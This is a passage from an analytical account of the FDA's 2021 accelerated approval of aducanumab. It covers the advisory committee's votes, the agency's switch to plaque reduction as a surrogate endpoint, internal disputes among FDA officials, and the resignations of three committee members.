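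It was also unclear who would benefit. In Massie's analysis, the advantage in EMERGE was mainly among patients over 70, men did better than women, and patients with mild dementia did better than those at an earlier stage. The last result fits poorly with the theory that treatment should begin early. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Emerson argued that the FDA would have to understand such differences before deciding which patients the drug was for.

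### PRIME and the effect on the disease

In the second discussion topic, the FDA told members that PRIME "is presented as supportive evidence". Kesselheim replied that the trial was not designed to show whether the drug works, and that it was hard to think of PRIME as supporting EMERGE because EMERGE had not convinced him. A member who found EMERGE convincing could reasonably have disagreed with the second point. No member voted yes, but four were uncertain.

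Emerson concluded, on more technical grounds, that PRIME did not meet the legal requirement for an "adequate and well controlled" trial. PRIME's investigators recruited groups of patients one after another, each with its own dose and a few patients on placebo, and changed the protocol 12 times. In the published analysis, they combined all the placebo patients and compared them with each dose group. Many of the patients being compared had entered the trial at different times and under different rules, so chance alone had not decided who got the drug and who got the placebo. The FDA conceded in its 2021 memorandum that this was "a factor" in the comparison, but still considered PRIME supportive because the benefit tended to increase with dose.

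The FDA's third question was whether Biogen had presented "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer’s disease pathophysiology". A pharmacodynamic effect is what a drug does to the body, not whether the patient gets better. Five members voted yes and six were uncertain, the most favourable result of any question. According to Oakes, the discussion affirmed that aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid.

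More than half the members were uncertain, even though the scans showed a large reduction in plaque. The FDA had also asked them to discuss tau, a protein that forms tangles inside nerve cells, and other markers of nerve damage. The evidence on tangles came from very small groups of patients who had extra scans or spinal taps, so a member who accepted the plaque results could easily have been unsure about the rest. The FDA had not asked whether clearing plaque helps patients, so a yes vote did not commit anyone to that view.

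### EMERGE as primary evidence

The FDA's last question began with 33 words of background about the "understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", the results of PRIME and the evidence of a biological effect. It then asked whether it was reasonable to consider EMERGE as primary evidence. Despite the FDA's own advice to keep voting questions neutral, this one presupposed that the exploratory analyses had provided understanding, which Massie and several members disputed. It also cited the biological evidence in the drug's favour, although six members had just said they were uncertain whether that evidence was strong.

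The discussion topic before the vote had a similar slant. The FDA asked whether what it had learned about ENGAGE "precludes independent consideration of Study 302" (EMERGE). Under that wording, EMERGE could be considered on its own unless something about ENGAGE ruled that out. Members thought Biogen had to explain convincingly why ENGAGE failed before anyone could rely on EMERGE, a view closer to the legal standard.

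The FDA's approach of taking each piece of evidence separately and combining them at the end has some merit, because it can stop one result from colouring the reading of another. But the FDA never asked the obvious final question of whether all the trials together showed that the drug worked. The committee voted separately on PRIME, which had 165 patients, but not on ENGAGE, which had ten times as many.

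The members mostly criticized the exploratory analyses. Alexander complained of an "extraordinary amount of explaining around the contrary findings". He rejected Biogen's fast-decline explanation because it involved so few patients. Emerson compared Biogen's analysis to the joke about a Texan who fires a shotgun at a barn and then paints a target around the holes, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA advisers tear apart case for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab*. Someone who searches a failed trial for patients who did well will usually find some, whether or not the drug works. But Biogen had a plausible reason for choosing the patients it did, since they had received the most drug.

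Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reported that the vote was on whether EMERGE could reasonably be considered primary evidence. Many other reports less accurately described it as a vote on approval. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* reported in its opening that the committee had voted not to recommend approval, and Alzforum wrote that the experts had "unanimously voted against approval". Emerson, who took part in the vote, summarized it in his slides as none for approval, ten against and one abstention.

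The shorthand is understandable because the FDA had told the committee that EMERGE provided the primary evidence of effectiveness, and Biogen had no other trial that could replace it. A member who voted no was in effect saying that the application did not meet the standard for traditional approval, and members such as Perlmutter talked openly about whether to approve the drug. But the vote did not settle whether the FDA could approve it on the grounds that it cleared plaque.

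### Objections to the committee

Samantha Budd Haeberlein of Biogen told Alzforum that the committee had "disregarded clinical evidence and patient experience". She said the company stood by its data and would respond to the statistical questions. She also said that, in the FDA's view, ENGAGE did not meaningfully weaken the evidence from EMERGE, and she repeated this in February 2021.

Some researchers outside the company also thought the committee had been too harsh. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, who later co-wrote Biogen's paper on the two trials, called the tenor of the meeting "dismissive of the important, positive signals in the data". He argued that EMERGE was the most encouraging evidence so far that a drug could change the course of Alzheimer's. Its main result was modest, but the secondary measures and biological markers supported it. He also partly accepted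 Biogen's dosing explanation of ENGAGE. Marwan Sabbagh and Jeffrey Cummings, two other Alzheimer's specialists, argued that approval could encourage companies to invest in more Alzheimer's drugs, which may well be true but has no bearing on whether this one works.

A commenter from Acumen Pharmaceuticals, another company developing Alzheimer's drugs, wrote that the FDA should not have expected members to "unsee" ENGAGE, but that Massie had been wrong to dismiss PRIME. He blamed the process more than the members, who had to weigh two conflicting FDA reviews in a short virtual meeting and had heard only one presented.

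Pink Sheet suggested that the virtual format had made the panel harsher. Two weeks earlier Robert Temple, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, had expressed a general worry about virtual committee meetings. People in a room look at each other, he said, and "think of things they didn’t think of before". He also had the impression that fewer members spoke at virtual meetings. Pink Sheet thought this had happened with aducanumab, where Emerson and Alexander dominated the discussion. It called it "almost unimaginable" that members would have been so scathing if the FDA's staff had been sitting at the same table. It also thought that the patients' testimony had less emotional force over an audio link, because it is harder to doubt people's accounts to their faces.

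This plausibly explains the tone, but it explains the votes less well. Pink Sheet itself accepted that the committee could have sided with Massie in any setting. Researchers who were not on the panel mostly agreed with the committee. Of the 21 whom Alzforum asked, 18 wanted more data before approval and two were unsure. In an industry newsletter's poll of more than 1,000 people, 71% thought the FDA should reject the application. Neither group was a random sample, and many had presumably followed the meeting, but they had not all been swayed by two forceful colleagues on a conference call. If the audio link did blunt the testimony, it's not clear that this harmed the committee's judgement, because the FDA had asked about the strength of the trial evidence, and members could not learn much about that from patients' accounts, however moving.

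### Dunn's answer on amyloid

Surrogate endpoints came up at the meeting, although the FDA had not asked the committee to vote on them. The San Diego consultant, whom Biogen paid, recalled that members had mentioned surrogate markers several times. He added that plaque scans alone could not serve as a surrogate in trials.

According to Emerson's slides, Dunn replied, "We're not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy." In a letter to the FDA's acting commissioner, the House Energy and Commerce and Oversight Committees (2021) cited the meeting transcript for the same statement. They also cited the official minutes and wrote that the advisory committee had not discussed accelerated approval.

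The answer was consistent with the written questions, in which the FDA had described biomarkers as a complement to clinical results, not a replacement for them. It also gave members who doubted that clearing plaque would help patients a good reason to drop the subject, because the head of the office reviewing the drug had just said that the FDA was not relying on plaque clearance.

After the FDA approved the drug on the basis of plaque, the consumer group Public Citizen published *The FDA’s reckless decision to approve aducanumab for treating Alzheimer’s disease* (2021), which accused Dunn of deliberately misleading the committee. Its evidence was an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that officials in Dunn's office had suggested accelerated approval to Biogen as one option in June 2019. But STAT also reported that the FDA and Biogen then chose standard approval, based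 on how patients did on the clinical scales. Dunn's answer therefore probably described the application accurately as of November 2020, and the STAT report does not show that he was already planning to use plaque instead. It does suggest that his office knew this was possible. Dunn could have told the members so and asked them whether plaque was a good enough surrogate.

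## The switch to accelerated approval, November 2020 to June 2021

After the committee's vote, the FDA's Office of Neuroscience kept arguing that aducanumab deserved approval. In January 2021 the agency moved its decision deadline from 7 March to 7 June, after Biogen answered a request for information with more data and analyses, NeurologyLive reported. Until early April, FDA staff were considering the drug for traditional approval. Senior officials then settled on accelerated approval in less than three weeks, without consulting the committee again.

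Accelerated approval had been one of several options at a formal meeting between the FDA and Biogen on 14 June 2019, according to the staff report of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce. This fits STAT's account. One aim of the joint analysis that the FDA and Biogen began that July was to find out which of five options proposed by the FDA the data supported. The House staff found no sign that the agency seriously considered accelerated approval before 7 April 2021. Pink Sheet, however, had run an article on why accelerated approval might or might not be open to the FDA a week after the committee met.

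### The article in JAMA

On 30 March 2021, committee members Caleb Alexander, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim argued in the medical journal JAMA that the evidence so far did not justify approving the drug, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*. They said post hoc analyses could suggest ideas for the next trial but could not justify approval. Madhav Thambisetty and Joel Perlmutter told Alzforum that they agreed, so at least five of the eleven voters still publicly supported the committee's conclusion.

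None of the members had seen Biogen's new analyses, and the FDA had not asked for their review. Alexander doubted seeing them would matter, since no amount of post hoc analysis could replace a well-run trial. Thambisetty wanted Biogen to publish its data in a peer-reviewed journal, which it had not yet done for either large trial.

In Alzforum's account, the three members' arguments were about the clinical results, and they did not discuss whether plaque could serve as a surrogate endpoint. They had little reason to, because Dunn had told them in November that the FDA was not using plaque that way.

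### The policy council

The next day, the FDA took the application to its Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior officials who advise on difficult decisions in the agency's drug centre. The council met on 31 March and 7 April to advise on whether the evidence of effectiveness justified approval. Its fifteen members included Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre, and Peter Stein, who ran its Office of New Drugs, which includes the Office of Neuroscience.

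Kevin Krudys, the neurology reviewer who had assessed the clinical evidence, presented the case for the drug. The clinical pharmacologists supported him with simulations in which a useless drug almost never produced results like aducanumab's. The statisticians replied that the pharmacologists had changed the definition of a false positive after seeing the data, by giving more weight to the secondary measures. Adding measures this way can lower the p-value even if the drug has almost no effect on them. The statisticians also said the simulations left out several ways a useless drug could appear to succeed, and so severely underestimated the risk of a false positive.

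Council members agreed that EMERGE was positive and that ENGAGE had failed, but disagreed on how much the failure counted against EMERGE. According to minutes published by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, only one member thought Biogen had provided substantial evidence of effectiveness. Another said that accepting an early trial such as PRIME as confirmation would be "tantamount to rewriting the level-of-evidence standard". A member also argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take it without benefit and brain swelling or bleeding would harm some of them. Most members recommended a third large trial that took account of what Biogen had learned about dosing.

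These FDA officials had heard both sides at length over two sessions, and most of them reached much the same view as the outside committee. That makes it harder to blame the November vote on the audio link or on two forceful members.

One senior leader suggested accelerated approval, saying that patients with an irreversible disease were waiting for treatment and would accept some uncertainty, and that the approach had worked well for cancer drugs. According to the minutes, the council did not discuss the suggestion further, "as this option had not been presented or otherwise discussed".

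Some early accounts wrongly said that the council had found the plaque results sufficient to support accelerated approval. One was a June 2021 summary of press coverage of the FDA's documents, published by Advisory Board, a health-care research firm. The mistake is understandable, because the FDA's memorandum on the decision goes straight from the council's meetings to the argument for accelerated approval. The minutes did not become public until December 2022.

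### The decision in April

After the second council meeting, officials in the Office of New Drugs began to discuss accelerated approval seriously, and Cavazzoni asked for a briefing to decide the matter. At the briefing on 26 April, Stein's and Dunn's offices proposed approving the drug on the basis of plaque reduction. The heads of the FDA's biologics and oncology centres joined the drug centre's leaders to consider the proposal. The table combines the positions taken at the briefing with those in the written reviews.

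| Position | Who held it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional approval | Kevin Krudys, clinical reviewer; the clinical pharmacology review team | EMERGE was highly persuasive and PRIME supported it; ENGAGE's failure did not undermine them |
| Accelerated approval | Billy Dunn, Office of Neuroscience; Peter Stein, Office of New Drugs; Patrizia Cavazzoni, drug centre; Peter Marks, biologics centre; Richard Pazdur, oncology centre; Issam Zineh, Office of Clinical Pharmacology; Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, Office of Medical Policy | The trials left doubt about benefit, but the drug clearly removed plaque, which was reasonably likely to predict benefit |
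| No approval | Tristan Massie, statistical reviewer; Sylva Collins, Office of Biostatistics | The two large trials conflicted, post hoc analyses could not resolve the conflict, and the link between plaque and benefit was weak |
| No recorded preference | ShaAvhrée Buckman-Garner, Office of Translational Sciences | She said she understood the arguments on both sides |

The divisions were less sharp than the table suggests. Krudys preferred traditional approval but thought the drug also qualified for accelerated approval. Zineh supported accelerated approval, although his reviewers had recommended traditional approval. These positions are compatible, because someone who finds the evidence sufficient for the stricter standard can also accept the looser one. Buckman-Garner oversaw both the statisticians and the pharmacologists, who were on opposite sides.

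Collins said there was not enough evidence for accelerated approval "or any other type of approval". The statisticians could have tried to take their objection to the FDA's Commissioner through a formal dispute process, as the head of another review office had done over eteplirsen. HHS OIG found that the disagreement over aducanumab remained informal and was still unresolved when the FDA approved the drug.

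The FDA told Biogen on 28 April that it was considering accelerated approval, and granted it forty days later. Cavazzoni said afterwards that she had cast a "very wide" net for advice within the agency and that, apart from the biostatisticians who had reviewed the data, there was general agreement that the FDA was on "very solid ground" (Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm’s ‘Complex’ Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*). This seems a fair description of the April briefing. But the council, a larger group, had mostly wanted another trial before approval, and the FDA named only four of its fifteen members among the supporters of accelerated approval.

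### The FDA's explanation

On the day of the approval, Dunn wrote to Nathan Fountain, the committee's chair. He acknowledged the ten votes against treating EMERGE as primary evidence and attributed them largely to the conflict with ENGAGE. He wrote that the committee's discussion of that uncertainty had helped lead the FDA to reconsider accelerated approval. The agency had discussed this route earlier in the drug's development, but the committee had not directly discussed it, "given the focus at that meeting on the evidence of clinical benefit".

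In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, a public statement issued the same day, Cavazzoni also pointed out that the committee had not discussed accelerated approval. A month later, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) wrote in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* that they, like the committee, had concluded that the clinical trials were "not adequate on their own" to demonstrate a benefit convincingly. On this account, the FDA had not overruled its advisers, because it agreed with them that the evidence did not support one kind of approval and then approved the drug on a ground they had not considered.

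Officials also credited the committee with prompting the change. They described its vote as a "reset point", and Cavazzoni said that what they heard "really shaped our thinking", according to Reuters' *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen*. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the neurology reviewers were still arguing for traditional approval before the policy council nearly five months after the vote. Drug-centre leaders told the House committees that the change came only after the council had responded unfavourably. The outside committee may have influenced individual council members, but the FDA's own officials apparently ruled out traditional approval.

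Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* described an extensive effort by the FDA's reviewers to counter or discount the committee's criticisms, including the unusual step of citing data on two drugs that the agency had not approved.

### The argument from plaque

Almost nobody disputed that aducanumab removed plaque. The FDA still had to judge whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and in its memorandum it gave several reasons for thinking so.

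The FDA began with the biology of Alzheimer's. Plaques are a defining feature of the disease and appear early, and inherited mutations that affect amyloid cause a familial form of it. The agency inferred that a drug that removes plaque has the potential to help. The biology makes plaque a sensible target, but many markers that are central to a disease are poor guides to whether a treatment works. In February 2018, in guidance for companies developing Alzheimer's drugs, the agency had written that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would be reasonably likely to predict benefit. It had not revised that guidance when it approved aducanumab.

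Most of the other reasons came from aducanumab's own trials. The FDA cited the clinical results of EMERGE and PRIME, a link across dose groups between plaque loss and slower decline, and reductions in markers of tau and nerve damage. It also cited early results from an extension study in which patients from EMERGE's high-dose group could resume treatment. By the time they entered the extension, those patients whose plaque had fallen below the usual cut-off for a positive scan had declined less than the rest.

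The comparison in the extension study is weak because it groups patients by how well the drug cleared their plaque, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how advanced their disease was. The FDA's pharmacologists had rejected Massie's patient-by-patient analysis on similar grounds, and patient-level results that favour the drug should be treated with the same caution.

Massie had other evidence against the link. If removing plaque slows decline, the change in plaque should account for a good part of the benefit in EMERGE. He estimated that it accounted for a smaller share at the high dose than at the low dose, and he could not rule out that the high-dose share was zero. Aducanumab also appeared to remove more plaque in patients without the APOE4 gene variant, who had benefited less than carriers in the large trials. These analyses of patients or subgroups have the same limitations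 as the earlier ones, but they were the best available check on whether plaque removal was behind the benefit, and they did not support that explanation.

The FDA's strongest argument drew on public data about six other antibodies aimed at amyloid, which its pharmacologists had reviewed. Those that removed little or no plaque had consistently failed to beat placebo in trials lasting 18 months to two years, while greater removal was associated with slower decline. On this reading, the earlier drugs failed because they removed too little plaque, so their failures were not evidence against the idea of removing it. Krudys added that some of the earlier trials had used too low a dose, enrolled patients at a later stage of the disease or included people with no amyloid in their brains.

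This was a reasonable answer to critics who cited the earlier failures, but in 2021 the favourable results in the pattern came from very few drugs. The FDA told the House committees that it had relied on three drugs with reported benefits as well as plaque removal: aducanumab, lecanemab from Biogen and its partner Eisai, and donanemab from Eli Lilly. The lecanemab and donanemab results came from mid-stage trials. With so few drugs, differences between the trials could have produced much of the pattern. A large trial of lecanemab later supported the FDA's view, but the agency did not have that result when it approved aducanumab.

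### A surrogate after the clinical results

Biogen had already measured aducanumab's effect on the clinical outcome in two large trials, with conflicting results. The usual reason for relying on a surrogate endpoint, to avoid a long wait for the clinical outcome, therefore did not apply.

The FDA recognized that this was unusual. It said in the memorandum that companies often ask to use a marker after their trials fail to show a benefit, and that such attempts to "rescue, or salvage" a failed trial are typically inappropriate. The marker is often poorly understood, the drug's effect on it may be uncertain, and there are usually few or no clinical data in the drug's favour. The agency considered aducanumab "fundamentally different" on all three counts.

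Stein gave a similar explanation in his own memo. He agreed that the evidence fell short of the standard for traditional approval. Accelerated approval always leaves some uncertainty, he wrote, usually because the clinical trials are still running, but in this case because they "strongly suggested but did not establish benefit". His argument is legally sound, since the statute doesn't limit accelerated approval to drugs whose trials are unfinished, but it depends heavily on how one reads EMERGE.

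In ENGAGE, the high dose removed a good deal of plaque without slowing decline on the main scale, so one of the two best tests of plaque removal as a surrogate counted against it. The FDA's pharmacologists thought the failure was a chance result, concentrated among patients who had enrolled before Biogen raised the dose. That may be right, but the committee had declined to accept the same explanation in November.

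Unmet need was the other main part of the FDA's case. Existing drugs eased symptoms for a time but did not clearly slow the disease. Stein argued that if the FDA waited for another trial, patients "could suffer irreversible loss of brain neurons and cognitive function and memory". Dunn and colleagues wrote that many patients and relatives had told the agency they would accept uncertainty in exchange for earlier access. The statute allows the FDA to consider this need. But delay harms patients only if the drug works, and unmet need doesn't make plaque a better predictor of whether it works. The same need also meant that millions of people might take an ineffective drug, which worried one council member.

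To deal with the remaining doubt, the FDA required Biogen to run a randomized trial after approval and said it could remove the drug from the market if the trial failed. Most of the policy council had wanted much the same trial before approval. Biogen had not designed one because accelerated approval had entered the review so late, and the FDA gave the company until August 2029 to finish. The FDA had justified approval by arguing that patients could not wait several years for another trial, but they might now wait eight years to learn whether the drug worked.

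### The question the committee never answered

The FDA was right that the committee had not voted on accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, made the same point when she blamed the controversy on "process problems" (Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*). She also suggested that seeing the FDA's internal disagreement might have influenced the members. It probably did, since several of them praised Massie's review, but a committee giving independent advice needs to know when the agency's own experts disagree.

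The committee's most relevant vote was on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, with five members in favour and six uncertain. The vote gives some support to the claim that aducanumab removes plaque, but not to the claim that removing plaque helps patients, because a member could have voted yes while thinking that plaque was a harmless by-product of the disease.

The discussion is more informative than the vote. Krudys wrote, in a passage the FDA reproduced in its memorandum, that members mostly accepted the effect on plaque "but were skeptical that this effect was related with changes on clinical endpoints". He favoured approval, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate their doubts. The FDA therefore had an indication that its advisers doubted the link between plaque and benefit.

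The committee's discussion still did not answer the legal question, because the FDA had not asked members to apply the "reasonably likely" standard. The meeting was about clinical benefit, and the members were discussing whether Biogen's trials had shown a link between amyloid reduction and that benefit. A scientist can doubt that a link has been demonstrated and still think it likely enough to act on. The FDA had also not asked the members to consider the other antibodies when judging that likelihood.

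The advisers' doubts about clinical benefit apply to only some of the FDA's reasons for accepting the surrogate. The biological argument and most of the evidence from other drugs did not depend on EMERGE or PRIME, so the committee's votes on those trials do not affect them. But the FDA also argued from aducanumab's own results, citing the clinical results of both trials in support of the surrogate, so it was relying partly on evidence that most of its advisers had already found unconvincing.

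The FDA could reply that it was now using this evidence only to show that a benefit was reasonably likely. Evidence too weak to prove a benefit may be enough for that. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate drugs, about three in ten of those with one successful and one failed trial worked. Neither Congress nor the FDA has said whether odds like these would be good enough, and the figure would change once the evidence on plaque and other antibodies was added. A committee of neurologists and statisticians could have helped with this kind of judgement.

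### Why the FDA did not go back

The FDA can convene an advisory committee at any stage of a review, so it could have consulted these members again, though the law did not require it to. Dunn gave no reason for not doing so in his letter to Fountain, Cavazzoni gave none in her statement on the approval, and the two gave none in the July article they wrote with Stein. The committee had not considered accelerated approval in November because that meeting focused on clinical benefit, but this doesn't explain why the FDA did not consult it again after changing the basis for approval.

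Lack of time may have been one reason the FDA didn't reconvene the advisory committee. It would have had two months between the second council meeting and the June deadline to prepare new papers and schedule a meeting. But it had already extended the review once to consider new analyses, and the November meeting had been held online in a single day.

The advisory committee could also have discussed new evidence. Eli Lilly had announced donanemab's results in January 2021 and published them in March. The FDA used these data to support the surrogate and told the House committees that not all of the evidence it relied on had been available in November. The new evidence was a fair reason for the agency to change its view of plaque, and also a reason to ask whether the advisory committee had changed its view. Some members might have been persuaded, but given the scepticism that Krudys recorded,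 a vote in favour would not have been assured.

In a letter of 23 June 2021, Cavazzoni called the application "one of the most complex" in recent history and wrote that "every opinion was heard", according to MDedge. The second claim was true of traditional approval, which the committee, the policy council and the review teams had all debated, but neither the committee nor the council had a chance to advise on accelerated approval.

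Cavazzoni defended switching to accelerated approval during a review more generally in July 2022, at a meeting on cancer drugs, without naming aducanumab. She said that companies and the FDA should plan for accelerated approval as early as possible, but that there would always be rare cases in which the agency realized only during a review that the data suited it. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reported her remarks and noted that Marks, who had supported the aducanumab decision, had acknowledged that companies sometimes used the pathway as "an off-ramp" for troubled applications.

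Her point is reasonable, since a rule against changing course could force the FDA to reject a drug that met the legal standard for one type of approval merely because the company had applied for another. But after a late change, any earlier advice may have addressed the wrong question, and a second meeting can correct that. In 2022 the FDA called a second meeting on an experimental treatment for the nerve disease ALS so that advisers could consider additional information. Pink Sheet suggested that the criticism over aducanumab may have contributed to that decision.

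## The three resignations, June 2021

Joel Perlmutter resigned from the committee on Monday 7 June 2021, the day of the approval. David Knopman followed on Wednesday and Aaron Kesselheim on Thursday. All three thought the evidence for aducanumab was too weak, but none left simply because the FDA had disagreed with the committee. Knopman and Kesselheim both said that a committee's role is only to advise.

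### Perlmutter

Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had been on the committee's roster since 2015, according to Endpoints News' *Adcomm member who warned about risk of approving Biogen's aducanumab has resigned*. He told the health news site STAT by email that he had quit because the FDA had made its ruling "without further discussion with our advisory committee". STAT's *FDA panel member resigns over controversial Alzheimer's therapy approval* (2021) dates his resignation to Monday, while Steenhuysen and O'Donnell's *Third member of US FDA advisory panel resigns over Alzheimer's drug approval* dates it to Tuesday. STAT got the date from Perlmutter, so he probably resigned on Monday and the news came out on Tuesday.

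In a later statement, quoted in Bloomberg News' *Harvard expert quits FDA panel as Biogen drug furor grows*, Perlmutter said he was "extraordinarily disappointed that our unbiased advisory committee review was not valued". He also repeated his November warning that approving a drug that might not work could set back research into better ones.

The FDA had overruled the committee before while Perlmutter was a member, when it approved eteplirsen in 2016. He had missed the meeting on that drug, as Fierce Biotech's *AdComm member quits over FDA approval of Biogen's Aduhelm* pointed out, and he stayed on after the approval. His main complaint about aducanumab was that the agency had not come back to the committee. A second meeting would have dealt with that, even if the FDA had still approved the drug. In his statements about aducanumab, he did not accuse the FDA of deciding in advance or mention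 accelerated approval.

### Knopman

Knopman, the Mayo Clinic neurologist, had not voted in November because the FDA had recused him. He is not on the FDA's roster for the meeting, although Newser's *3rd FDA Adviser Resigns Over Alzheimer's Drug* placed him on the panel that voted. Only two of the ten members who voted against treating EMERGE as primary evidence resigned.

Accounts also differ on why the FDA excluded Knopman from the panel. Bloomberg News attributed the recusal to his public criticism of the trial results. But Fierce Biotech's *Biogen wins reprieve as critic recused from aducanumab panel*, published in the week of the meeting, reported that the FDA had cited conflicts of interest. According to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus*, Knopman had been a site investigator for ENGAGE, one of the doctors who ran the trial at individual clinics. The two explanations are easy to confuse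 because his criticism appeared in a journal the same week as the meeting.

Knopman had written that article, *Failure to demonstrate efficacy of aducanumab*, with David Jones of the Mayo Clinic and Michael Greicius of Stanford. It analysed the results that Biogen had presented in December 2019, so its criticism did not depend on Massie's review. In a written comment to the FDA, quoted by Alzforum, Knopman said he "desperately" wished for a treatment that substantially slowed the disease, but called the evidence for this one "terribly weak". Although Knopman was recused, Michael Carome of Public Citizen quoted his opinion to the committee at the meeting.

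Knopman also told the FDA that Biogen should run a third trial at the high dose. If the benefits were "truly substantial", he wrote, the company could recruit quickly and would need only several hundred patients. That number depends on the size of the benefit, because halving the effect a trial has to detect quadruples the number of patients it needs. Biogen had planned for a difference of half a point on the CDR-SB, with about 1,100 patients in the high-dose and placebo groups of each trial. Detecting a full point would therefore take about 275 patients, and detecting the 0.39 points seen in EMERGE would take about 1,800. A trial of several hundred patients might well have missed the benefit Biogen was reporting.

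In his resignation email, Knopman called it "indefensible" to approve the drug on a biomarker when 18 months of treatment had shown no consistent clinical benefit. He added that the approval appeared "foreordained", according to a CNN report republished by WRAL TechWire. He told The Washington Post that he wanted no part in a "sham process", McKnight's Senior Living reported. In Medscape's *Two FDA Panel Members Resign Over Alzheimer's Drug Approval* (2021), he complained of "biased questions" at the November meeting and called the whole saga "deeply disrespectful to the committee members".

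### Kesselheim

Kesselheim gave the fullest explanation for resigning. He told Healthline (2021) that he had advised the committee since 2015, became a permanent member in 2019, and was due to serve until early 2023. In his letter to Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, he called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Most news reports led with that line, but much of the letter was about how the FDA had used the committee.

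He wrote that the agency had switched to accelerated approval "at the last minute", on the "debatable premise" that the drug's effect on amyloid was likely to help patients. The FDA had "specifically excluded" this premise from the committee's discussion, he added, according to The Hill's *Third member of FDA advisory panel resigns over Alzheimer's drug approval*. To him, some of the questions seemed "slanted to yield responses that would favor the drug’s approval", according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*. He wrote that members had not had enough time to discuss their concerns about the data, and that the agency owed the country a detailed justification for going against their advice.

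Later that summer, Kesselheim described the November meeting in the Hastings Center webinar *Breakthrough or Breakdown*. He said that at most committee meetings the FDA presents one point of view and the company another, so members can see the controversy. This time, he said, the two seemed to agree fully and to be looking to the committee for "a sort of a validation".

He also worried about precedent, telling STAT that the approval would encourage companies to seek accelerated approval at the last minute, after their trials had fallen short. He recognized in his letter that the FDA, not Biogen, had made the late switch. But the incentive for other companies is much the same, since they have less reason to finish a trial properly if the FDA may rescue a failed application unprompted.

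Kesselheim's letter linked aducanumab to eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug he had also voted against. He told Healthline that he had been very disappointed by eteplirsen's approval, but he had stayed and later accepted a permanent seat. After aducanumab he concluded that the FDA was "not presently capable of adequately integrating the Committee’s scientific recommendations" into its decisions. His first meeting had been about drisapersen, another muscular dystrophy drug, which the FDA turned down. He thought the agency had worked as it should in that case.

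He described both approvals as decisions to ignore the committee's clear recommendations, but eteplirsen is the better example of the FDA rejecting its advisers' answer. The FDA asked the eteplirsen panel about the surrogate endpoint, and senior officials then overruled both the panel, whose vote Fierce Biotech called narrow, and the agency's own reviewers. The aducanumab vote was lopsided, and the office leading the review wanted approval, but the FDA never asked the committee about the surrogate endpoint that became the basis for approval.

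### What the three men were objecting to

The three men who resigned made separate complaints about the evidence, about a decision made in advance, and about the change in the legal basis for approval. One could be valid even if the others were not. Many reports instead presented the resignations as a protest against the FDA for ignoring a nearly unanimous vote.

All three said the evidence was weak. The FDA agreed about the clinical trials, at least enough to give up on traditional approval, so the remaining scientific dispute was about whether removing plaque was likely to help. Agencies and their advisers ordinarily have such disagreements, and committee members have to be able to accept losing them. Kesselheim and Perlmutter had both stayed on after the FDA approved eteplirsen.

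Knopman's charge that the approval was decided in advance is partly right. The Office of Neuroscience had decided by November, and this showed in the joint briefing document and the wording of the questions. But the FDA as a whole had not decided. In the spring of 2021, most of its policy council still wanted another trial first. The council's doubts became public only after Knopman had resigned, so the process looked more settled to him than it was.

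The complaint that the FDA changed the legal basis for approval, which Kesselheim made in detail, is the best supported. Dunn acknowledged in his letter of 7 June that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The complaint also doesn't depend on whether aducanumab works or on anyone's motives. Perlmutter made a similar objection about the lack of further discussion, but he did not mention the legal basis.

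### The members who stayed

The FDA sets the committee's core at nine voting members, so the committee lost a third of them in four days. Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval* named the six who remained: Caleb Alexander, Nathan Fountain, Richard Kryscio, Michelle Mielke, Bruce Ovbiagele and the consumer representative, Dawndra Jones. Perlmutter and Knopman were two of the three voting members whose only listed expertise was neurology.

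Some of those who kept their seats were just as critical. Alexander told CNN that the United States approves drugs "based on data, not based on theory". Emerson, who had been a temporary member in November, told STAT that the FDA had previously gone against committees he sat on, but never when nobody had voted for the drug. He would still serve again if asked, because he thought it important for outside experts to have a voice.

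On 28 July, the three who had resigned, together with Alexander, Kryscio, Ovbiagele and Emerson, published *Revisiting FDA approval of aducanumab* (Alexander, Knopman and colleagues, 2021) in the New England Journal of Medicine, which printed it on 26 August. They discussed whether amyloid is a suitable surrogate endpoint, which the FDA had not asked in November, and concluded that considering this question "casts doubt on the wisdom of the decision". They also wrote that before the approval the FDA had not indicated that it considered amyloid even a valid marker of a drug's biological effect, "much less an acceptable surrogate endpoint for clinical trials". The House Energy and Commerce and Oversight Committees later quoted this passage.

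The committee never gave an answer on the surrogate, and the article is the closest thing to one. Six of its seven authors held permanent voting seats on the day of the approval, which is two-thirds of the committee. If the FDA had gone back to the committee in the spring of 2021, Knopman would presumably have had to recuse himself again, but the other five would have been a majority of the remaining eight. The FDA would probably have faced another difficult meeting. The article is not equivalent to a vote, though. The authors wrote it after the approval, when three of them had already resigned in response, and they had not heard the FDA present its case on plaque or questioned its pharmacologists. The FDA might also have added temporary members with other views.

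### The FDA's replies

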